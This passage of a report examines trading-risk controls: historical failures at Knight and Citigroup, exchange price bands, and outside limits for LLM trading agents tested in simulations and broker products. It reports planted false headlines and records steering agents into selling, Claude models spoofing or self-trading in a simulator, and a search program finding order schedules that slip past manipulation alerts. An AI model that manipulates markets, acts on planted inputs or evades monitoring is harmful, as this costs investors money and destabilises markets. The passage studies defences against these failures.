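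The rule also requires controls against duplicate orders and against orders with the wrong price or size, judged one at a time or over a short period. Knight needed the checks for duplicates and for orders over a short period. Its trades that morning averaged about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of a single order would have stopped very few of them. By contrast, a low enough limit on each order would have blocked most of Citigroup's mistaken basket.

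Every year the broker must review its controls, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. Knight reviewed its controls before the rule took effect and concluded that it complied. The review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, so it could not reveal that one was missing.

RTS 6, an EU regulation on algorithmic trading that Britain kept after leaving the EU, requires trading firms to test that an algorithm works correctly with the exchange's systems, check its behavior under market stress, and introduce it in a controlled way. Such tests can miss faults that arise between systems. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that Citigroup had tested its systems one by one but never followed an order through all of them. Knight's new code worked, so testing it would not have revealed the fault either.

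RTS 6 also requires a kill function that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders. Its value depends on how quickly someone uses it. Knight took 45 minutes to stop its router, and Citigroup took 18 minutes in May 2021 even after the exchange had noticed the problem. Cancelling orders also does not reverse completed trades, so Knight would still have had to sell whatever it had bought by then.

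Blocking an order can cause a loss if it leaves half of a pair of trades undone. In May 2018 Citigroup was supposed to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price to move a client's holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its limit of €20 million. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two, and sent an order for 2 million shares without the matching sale. The purchase pushed up the closing price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

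### Price bands and pauses

Exchanges have their own controls, which apply no matter which firm's program is at fault. In June 2010 they began to pause trading in a stock for five minutes after a sharp price move, according to an SEC bulletin for investors. On 31 May 2012 the SEC approved a replacement, Limit Up-Limit Down, which prevents trades outside a band around the recent price.

For most large stocks, the band normally extends 5 percent above and below the average price of the past five minutes. If that average is $100, nobody can trade below $95 or above $105. If sellers at $95 still have no buyers after 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. A mistaken order usually clears within the 15 seconds. The pause gives buyers and sellers time to find a new price when the share's value may really have changed.

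Market-wide circuit breakers apply to all stocks. A 7 or 13 percent fall in the S&P 500 normally stops trading for 15 minutes, and a 20 percent fall stops it for the rest of the day.

Price bands and trading pauses limit the price at which a runaway program trades, but not how much it trades. A program that buys thousands of different stocks close to their current prices could lose its owner a large amount of money without triggering either control.

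### The pauses of 24 August 2015

Limit Up-Limit Down had its hardest early test on the morning of Monday, August 24, 2015. According to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), SPY, the most heavily traded S&P 500 fund, had fallen more than 5 percent before the market opened at 9:30. E-Mini futures had reached their own 5 percent limit on declines.

InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, citing SEC figures, reports that trading then paused 1,278 times. Of these pauses, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that investors trade like shares. Four out of five exchange-traded products had no pauses, but those affected averaged more than three each, which suggests that five minutes was often too short for enough buyers to return. A five-second pause seemed to work in the 2010 flash crash, but it stopped the contract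 that was leading the fall, whereas in 2015 hundreds of funds stopped and restarted at different times.

Arbitrage normally keeps a fund's price close to the value of the shares it owns, but it is difficult when those shares aren't trading. The New York Stock Exchange's own safeguards kept nearly half of the stocks held by these funds from starting to trade there at 9:30 that morning. Two protections designed separately may therefore have interfered with each other. The law firm Katten notes that the SEC staff also discussed the lack of a uniform approach among exchanges.

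A fund that follows the Nasdaq 100 also had extreme price swings, even though every Nasdaq stock opened on time, so late openings can't be the whole explanation. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy attribute the pauses to a surge in trading volume combined with a withdrawal of liquidity. Funds that usually moved closely with the S&P 500 were more likely to pause, while those with high share turnover were less likely to.

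The ICI, which represents American fund companies, says that the price bands worked but agrees with exchange executives that flaws in the market's trading rules caused the disorder. It has an interest in blaming the rules rather than the design of its members' funds, but at least one later change suggests that it was partly right. When nobody trades a stock in the opening auction, there is no opening price on which to base the first band. According to an SEC document, an amendment to the plan now uses the previous day's close instead. This prevents a single odd quote at the open from setting the band, though the previous close is out of date if important news came out overnight.

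### The FCA's review of 2025

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found that all ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran these controls on an internal server that every order had to pass through, so an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm. The AI modules in the FMSB review are subject to similar limits on price, order size and position.

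The weaknesses were mostly in testing and in deciding who was responsible. Some firms tested their algorithms against too few market scenarios. Those that used other companies' algorithms relied on the seller's tests, and some lacked a good technical understanding of how those algorithms had been developed. Some firms had not recorded who was in charge of which control, and some compliance staff had a weak understanding of how the controls worked. The FCA required formal assurances of improvement from two of the ten firms (FCA, *Information on algorithmic trading controls*, 2025).

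These results are encouraging, and the FCA also found that firms' self-assessments had improved since its 2018 review. But it relied mainly on documents that the firms had written about themselves, supplemented by data requests and meetings, and did not report testing the controls with faulty orders. Firms' own assessments can miss problems, as Knight's did in 2011 when it found its controls adequate.

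## Limits that hold when an AI agent fails

Many of the firms in the FCA's review had limits that a faulty trading program could not exceed. A retail customer's LLM agent may be limited only by a sentence in its instructions, such as "never lose more than 3 percent of the account". Whether that limit holds depends on how the model interprets the sentence, along with the news and prices, when it generates the next order.

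### Why limits should sit outside the model

Wang and Saxena argue that ordinary code should enforce an agent's limits, and that nothing the model writes should be able to change them. One of their examples is a rule against putting more than 2 percent of a portfolio into any new position. The evidence for the argument's three premises is uneven.

One argument for these limits assumes that the model is too slow to react in a shock. In 2010 the E-Mini fell more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes, about as long as TradingAgents takes to make one decision. The argument is strong for teams of agents and for any agent that checks the market on a timer, but weaker for an agent that makes a single model call as soon as the price moves.

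The model's inputs may also be false. The earlier experiments with planted news and false account records support this well, and false information also reaches real markets. In April 2025, according to the AFM, an account on X with just over 1,100 followers falsely claimed that President Trump was considering a pause on tariffs. The S&P 500 went from a loss of 4.7 percent to a gain of 3.4 percent within minutes, before the White House denied the story.

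The model also judges its own risk from those same inputs. If the software wrongly reports that an agent owns no shares, the agent will conclude that buying more is within its limit. A better design, such as one that adds a second model as a risk manager, might not escape this problem. Wang and Saxena tried something close to this with a prompt in which analysts summarized the market and a risk manager urged the trader to protect capital. DeepSeek still sold in at least 25 of 27 cases after each bad headline, and Luna in at least 20. Without a headline, the same prompt led to sales in only 4 or 5 of 27 cases. Advice to protect capital may even encourage a model to sell when the headline is false.

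Checks inside the model worked better in other tests. The agent team with an aggregator resisted most planted news, and a one-sentence reminder about conduct made Claude Sonnet trade with itself much less often. These measures are worth having, but neither worked every time, as a limit on losses must.

Limits enforced by code outside the model also depend on data. Citigroup's software used −1 as a price when its feed failed, so these limits should block orders when there is no valid price. They can also cover only what the code can calculate, such as order size or account losses, and not whether a chief executive has really resigned.

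### Fifteen designs and seven code releases

Wang and Saxena rated 15 published designs on whether their papers describe such controls. Two people scored each design against a checklist, giving full, partial or no credit. No design received full credit for any of the four controls that concern market stress.

| Control | Designs with partial credit | Designs with no credit |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning of a crash | 5 | 10 |
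| Fast reaction that does not wait for the model | 3 | 12 |
| Limits on losses | 6 | 9 |
| Recovery after a crash | 7 | 8 |

Systems that received partial credit for limits often had weak ones. TradingAgents has a risk team that can overrule a trade, but the team works by exchanging messages, so it is as slow as the rest of the system. FinMem becomes more cautious after losses but has no loss limit at which it must stop trading.

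The paper says its scoring rules leave no room for subjective judgment, but when a language model applied the same checklist, its ratings differed from the human ratings on 53 percent of the judgments. The researchers conclude that the work needs human experts. The disagreement may also mean that the rules require more judgment than the paper claims.

The code audit is firmer evidence because anyone can check the lines it cites. Claude Sonnet 5.5 examined each of the seven public releases three times, and the three runs agreed on 56 of 63 ratings. A separate program searched for code that sends orders or limits risk. The researchers settled the disagreements with another reading of the code.

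None of the seven releases enforces a stop-loss, a position limit or a drawdown limit outside the LLM. In TradingAgents, the model writes a stop-loss figure into a report, but no code acts on it. FinAgent includes a stop-loss strategy that the rest of the program never calls. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but its release contains neither. FinMem's paper describes a cautious mode that is disabled in its release.

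These agents are research prototypes that can't send live orders, so an outside limit would have had nothing to block. The audit therefore doesn't show that commercial agents lack limits. The risk comes from people using the code for live trading. TradingAgents has more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, and anyone who connects it to a brokerage account has to add the limits themselves.

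Wang and Saxena say the designs fall below the standard existing rules set for conventional algorithms. The comparison is a little unfair, since those rules bind brokers and trading firms, not researchers. The rules also don't protect customers from every loss. A broker's credit limit keeps customers from spending money they don't have, but it wouldn't stop an agent from putting a whole $1,000 account into one bad stock.

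### Three controls in a simulated crash

To measure the effect of the missing controls, Wang and Saxena added them to the simulated market described earlier, in which each agent holds 300 shares of a stock worth $100.

The automatic halt blocks an agent's new orders for ten minutes after a sharp price fall, without calling the model. It triggers when the price drops within 60 seconds by more than three times the standard deviation of its one-minute changes in calm periods. With the simulation's settings, that threshold is roughly 16 cents.

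The hard limits cap each position at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3 percent of the value of a full position, or about $900. They use the broker's prices, not anything the model has read. The third control requires corroboration, which the fake headline lacks.

The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 agents that decide as DeepSeek did.

| Controls | Fake headline | Sale over ten minutes | 2010-sized crash |
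|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Corroboration completely prevents the headline crash but has no effect on the other two crashes, because the agents in those sell in response to price, not news. It also has to work for nearly all agents. When it failed for half of the 400 agents, the headline still crashed the market in 88 percent of runs. That left about 200 agents selling, roughly the number that caused a crash without any controls.

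The hard limits stop agents from deepening a crash already under way, because an agent that has lost 3 percent can no longer sell. They are less effective against the headline because the first agents sell before they have lost anything. The price still fell by at least 5 percent in 6 percent of the runs with the headline.

The automatic halt was the only control that worked on its own against all three shocks. Combined with the hard limits, it kept every fall within 1.1 percentage points of its level without agents in all 15 variations of the market. It also removed the harm from faster agents, keeping the 2010-sized crash at 9.2 percent even when they made decisions every minute.

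The team that proposed the controls produced these results in a market it designed, where every agent had the controls. The tested halt responds only to falls, so it would not have stopped an agent from buying shares as they soared during the false tariff story of April 2025. A position limit would have restricted how many the agent could buy.

### Stopping and selling

A stop-loss order sells the shares when the price reaches a set level, which is what many investors would expect a loss limit to do. In the simulation, replacing the hard limit with a stop-loss at the same 3 percent made the price fall by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks.

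The 400 agents own 120,000 shares, and each share sold lowers the price by at least 0.04 cents. If all the agents sold in the same second, the price would fall by at least $48 before anyone could respond. In practice, the first sales push other agents past their 3 percent limits, and those agents' sales push more agents past theirs. Even with the automatic halt switched on, the 2010-sized crash turned into a collapse in all 150 runs, because the stop-loss orders bypassed the halt.

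An agent that only stops trading adds no sales, so the chain doesn't start. The size of the collapse probably depends on the agents having similar purchase prices and identical limits. Real investors buy at different times and set different limits, which would spread out their sales.

For a single owner, choosing between a stop-loss order and a halt is harder than the simulation suggests. A stop-loss order for 50 shares of a large company barely moves the price, and it protects the owner if the company is heading for bankruptcy. A halt leaves the owner holding the shares as the price falls. Halting does better in the simulation because the value traders always bring the price back to what the share is worth. Wang and Saxena did test a share that lost 8 percent of its true value, but it lost value only once. With the halt and hard limits, its price ended within 0.1 percent of the new value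 instead of far below it.

An owner can avoid much of this conflict by limiting the position before anything goes wrong. If an agent may not borrow and may put no more than 5 percent of an account into one stock, the account loses at most 5 percent when that stock falls to zero, even if no one sells during the fall.

### Why the exchange's price band missed the crash

Wang and Saxena also gave the simulated market the price band that American exchanges use for large stocks. In 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents, the band never triggered a trading pause after the fake headline.

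The band follows the average price of the last five minutes. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price. Suppose a share trades at $100 for one minute, then falls steadily to $92 over the next four. Its five-minute average is then $96.80, and the bottom of the band, 5 percent lower, is $91.96. The price has dropped 8 percent but is still just inside the band.

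The band was more useful in the faster, 2010-sized crash. It paused trading about twice per run and limited the fall to 12.9 percent, compared with 17.3 percent without it. But the simulated stock trades thinly, and exchanges generally allow smaller stocks a wider band than the one tested, so a real pause in such a stock could be even less likely.

### What false halts cost

A sensitive halt will also stop agents when nothing is wrong. In the simulation, two agents selling at almost the same time can trigger it.

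In a calm hour, the halt stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average. It stopped 400 Gemini agents, which trade more, 2.4 times, or for about 24 minutes of the hour. Raising the trigger from three standard deviations to five reduced the average to 0.2 halts for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. Combined with the hard limits, the halt with the higher trigger still kept the fall in each shock within 1.5 points of its level without agents.

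With both controls on, the Gemini agents' trading fell from 9.8 to 4.1 percent of their holdings per hour. The position cap seems to explain much of that drop. It equaled the 300 shares each agent already held, so no agent could buy until it had sold some. With a cap of 600 shares, the agents traded as much as they had without controls, and the hard limits protected the market almost as well.

A ten-minute false halt costs almost nothing to an agent that holds shares for months. A market-making agent would lose income and might be unable to close a position it had just opened, so its halt should still allow orders that reduce its holdings.

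### A separate test of order checks

*TradeGauntlet*, the simulator that Nandi and colleagues used to look for spoofing by Claude models, tests a different kind of outside control, one that checks each order before it reaches the market.

A basic check rejects an order more than twice as large as the quantity normally on offer at the best prices. It also rejects an order that would trade against one of the agent's own orders, or that would put the agent's orders at a third price level on one side of the book. The size limit applies to each order separately, so the check would reject one order for 60 lots (standard trading units) but could accept six orders for 10 lots each. A stricter version also caps the total size of the agent's unfilled orders on each side.

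Sonnet completed 15 percent less trading under the stricter version, mostly because of rules unrelated to self-trading. Of 89 rejected orders, 63 broke the rule on price levels, 16 would have traded with the agent's own orders, and 9 exceeded the cap on the total. A check for self-trading alone would probably have prevented the same violations with less lost trading.

The reminder about conduct also affected trading differently across models. It caused no detectable drop in Sonnet's trading, but it reduced Claude Haiku's by 2.8 lots per session, about a fifth of its trades, even though Haiku almost never traded with itself.

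Nandi and colleagues warn against treating a record with no violations as proof that an agent behaves well. If a check rejects every order that would trade against one of the agent's own orders, no such trades will occur, however badly the agent behaves. To judge the agent, a broker has to look at the orders the agent tried to send.

They then used a search program to look for ways around the rules. It tried different sizes, prices and timings of false orders, and kept the ones that gained most from moving the price without setting off an alert. The 24 schedules it found raised no alerts in 2,400 new sessions. Capping total unfilled orders at twice the normal quantity cut the best gains by 37 to 44 percent, and halving the cap cut them by 59 to 67 percent.

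A detector trained on examples caught all 2,400 sessions, but the examples were schedules of the same type. It also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a legitimate market maker. The schedules triggered alerts more often when the researchers replayed them on real price movements. With no checks on orders, they triggered alerts in 16 to 23 of 30 periods, although a new search on real prices reduced this to 3 or 4.

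The sums depend on how strongly the simulated price reacts to displayed orders, which the researchers partly chose and partly estimated from one day of trading in 2012. The practical lesson, that a cap reduces what a manipulative program can gain even when no detector recognizes the manipulation, depends less on those settings.

### What brokers provide

For a 2026 comparison carried by Boston 25 News, the consumer-finance site Finder read the disclosures of five companies that offer trading agents to retail customers.

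| Product | Account the agent uses | Controls in the disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood Agentic Trading | Separate, with its own funds | A notice for every trade, and disconnection at any time |
| Coinbase for Agents | Separate sub-account | Customer sets limits on capital, assets and trade size |
| Coinbase Advisor | Not described | Customer approves every action |
| Public Agents | Customer's account at Public | Customer approves each agent before it starts |
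| SoFi with Composer | Not described | Customer sets the rules in advance and can test them on past data |
| Webull MCP Server | Customer's main account | No separate account described |

A separate account is the simplest limit outside the model, and probably the most valuable. If a customer puts $1,000 into the account and the agent cannot borrow or transfer in more money, it can lose at most $1,000. An agent connected to the customer's main account could lose far more from the same mistake.

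A cap on trade size gives limited protection because an agent can make many small trades. Suppose an agent buys and sells a crypto token once a minute and loses 0.2 percent of the account's value to the spread each time. No single trade looks unusual, but the account loses half its value in about six hours. A 5 percent daily loss limit would stop the agent after 26 minutes. Of the products compared, only Coinbase for Agents lists customer-set caps on capital and trade size, and none lists a daily loss limit.

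Robinhood notifies customers of a trade after it has happened. These notices can reveal a runaway agent, but only if the customer is looking at their phone. Robinhood's support staff can also compare a customer's instruction with what the agent did, which may explain a loss but doesn't reverse it.

On all five platforms, the customer bears the loss. Robinhood says it does not control, supervise or audit the agents its customers connect. Webull accepts no liability for losses from automated decisions. Coinbase Advisor is a registered investment adviser with a legal duty to act in its customers' interest, yet its terms make customers fully responsible for their own trading.

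The Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers up to $500,000 per customer when an American brokerage fails and assets are missing, but it does not cover losses from an agent's bad trade at a solvent broker.

Finder compared the companies' statements without checking how well their controls work, and a court might not enforce a disclaimer. Still, under these terms, customers should expect to pay for an agent's mistakes.

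### When a person has to approve

Human approval works best for rare, large or irreversible actions. Software can hold a transfer until someone approves it, so a message asking Nik Pash to confirm a gift of 52 million tokens would very likely have prevented Lobstar Wilde's loss. Boston 25 News says that none of the brokers' safeguards would have stopped the giveaway, partly because the mistake happened within seconds, but speed does not matter if the transfer has to wait for approval.

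Requiring approval for each order works badly when there are too many. The manipulated agent in *TradeTrap* made 391 trades in a month, or 17 to 18 per trading day. Few owners would study each one, and Citigroup's trader dismissed a whole box of warnings at once. It is more realistic to require approval only for trades above a set amount. The software must then count related orders together, or the agent could split a large trade into pieces that need no approval.

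If a request for the owner to approve a trade contains only the agent's explanation, a false headline can mislead the owner as well as the model. The request should show the current price, the broker's record of holdings, and the source of any news behind the trade. Software outside the model should fill in the price and holdings.

If the owner takes 30 minutes to approve an order, the price of a share with 30 percent annual volatility will typically have moved about 0.5 percent. The owner should therefore approve a quantity, a worst acceptable price and an expiry time, and the software should reject any order outside those terms.

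Slow approval may reduce the risk of a crash. In the simulation, spreading out the agents' decisions made the headline crash less likely, and owners who answer at different times of day would spread the orders out much further. Nobody has tested this with real customers, who might all react to the same alarming notice.

Public instead asks the customer to approve the agent once, before it starts. This approval can catch a foolish strategy, but it doesn't protect the customer if a sensible strategy later acts on a false report.

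Stopping an agent should never require its cooperation or a long procedure. Wang and Saxena recommend that a person always be able to withdraw an agent's authority to trade. They cite a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72 percent of American banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures. A kill switch still depends on someone noticing the problem, so it works best alongside an automatic limit that acts when no one is watching.

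### Where regulators stand

European regulators have been clearest that responsibility lies with the firm. The AFM holds firms accountable for whatever their models do. It cites the same position from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which says that regulated firms using AI must still meet all their obligations under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services.

The AFM proposes that every agent able to send, change or cancel orders should have a "sponsor-of-record", a person or company responsible for it. Any agents it creates would inherit its regulatory status. The AFM's April 2026 report is an exploratory study, so these are proposals for debate and not rules.

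Naming a sponsor for an agent would help an authority find someone to question after a crash, but it wouldn't settle how to divide the losses. The AFM would place responsibility on those who design, deploy, operate, supervise or otherwise benefit from an agent. For a retail agent, that could include the customer, the broker and the company that built the model.

The AFM also wants firms to test whether their models react the same way as other firms' models under stress. Limits on individual accounts don't remove this risk, because 400 agents can each stay within their limits and still crash a thin market together. A firm can't easily run such a test alone because it doesn't know what its competitors' models will do. The AFM therefore says supervisors should look at how models interact, and asks whether supervisors need new powers to intervene.

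The report also finds a gap in protection for retail investors, because EU rules on suitability and disclosure apply to licensed advisers but not to general-purpose chatbots that recommend shares. The AFM suggests standard warnings for such tools. A warning might make a person pause, but it wouldn't stop an agent from passing the recommendation straight to a broker.

American regulators have mostly applied their existing rules. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms, named autonomous agents as a top concern in its 2026 report and expects firms to supervise the AI tools they use. Its rules apply to any technology, according to Boston 25 News, but they were not written for outside agents chosen by customers, which a broker can't supervise as easily as its own software.

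CFTC chair Michael Selig said on 12 May that the agency might write rules on the use of AI by exchanges and other firms it regulates (Corso, 2026, *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon*). A new task force had begun meeting companies interested in the technology. Risk.net's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair* reports that some of these firms want to build AI models into trading advice and exchange software. Selig thinks such programs will need guardrails, but he doesn't want to stifle innovation.

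In June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent 13 questions to the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins. Wang and Saxena report that the lawmakers asked about correlated trading and herding by AI agents at registered brokers. The lawmakers also asked who is accountable when an agent makes the decision, and whether a broker keeps its usual obligations when another company's AI places the trade. There had been no reports of a public reply from the SEC when Boston 25 News published its comparison.
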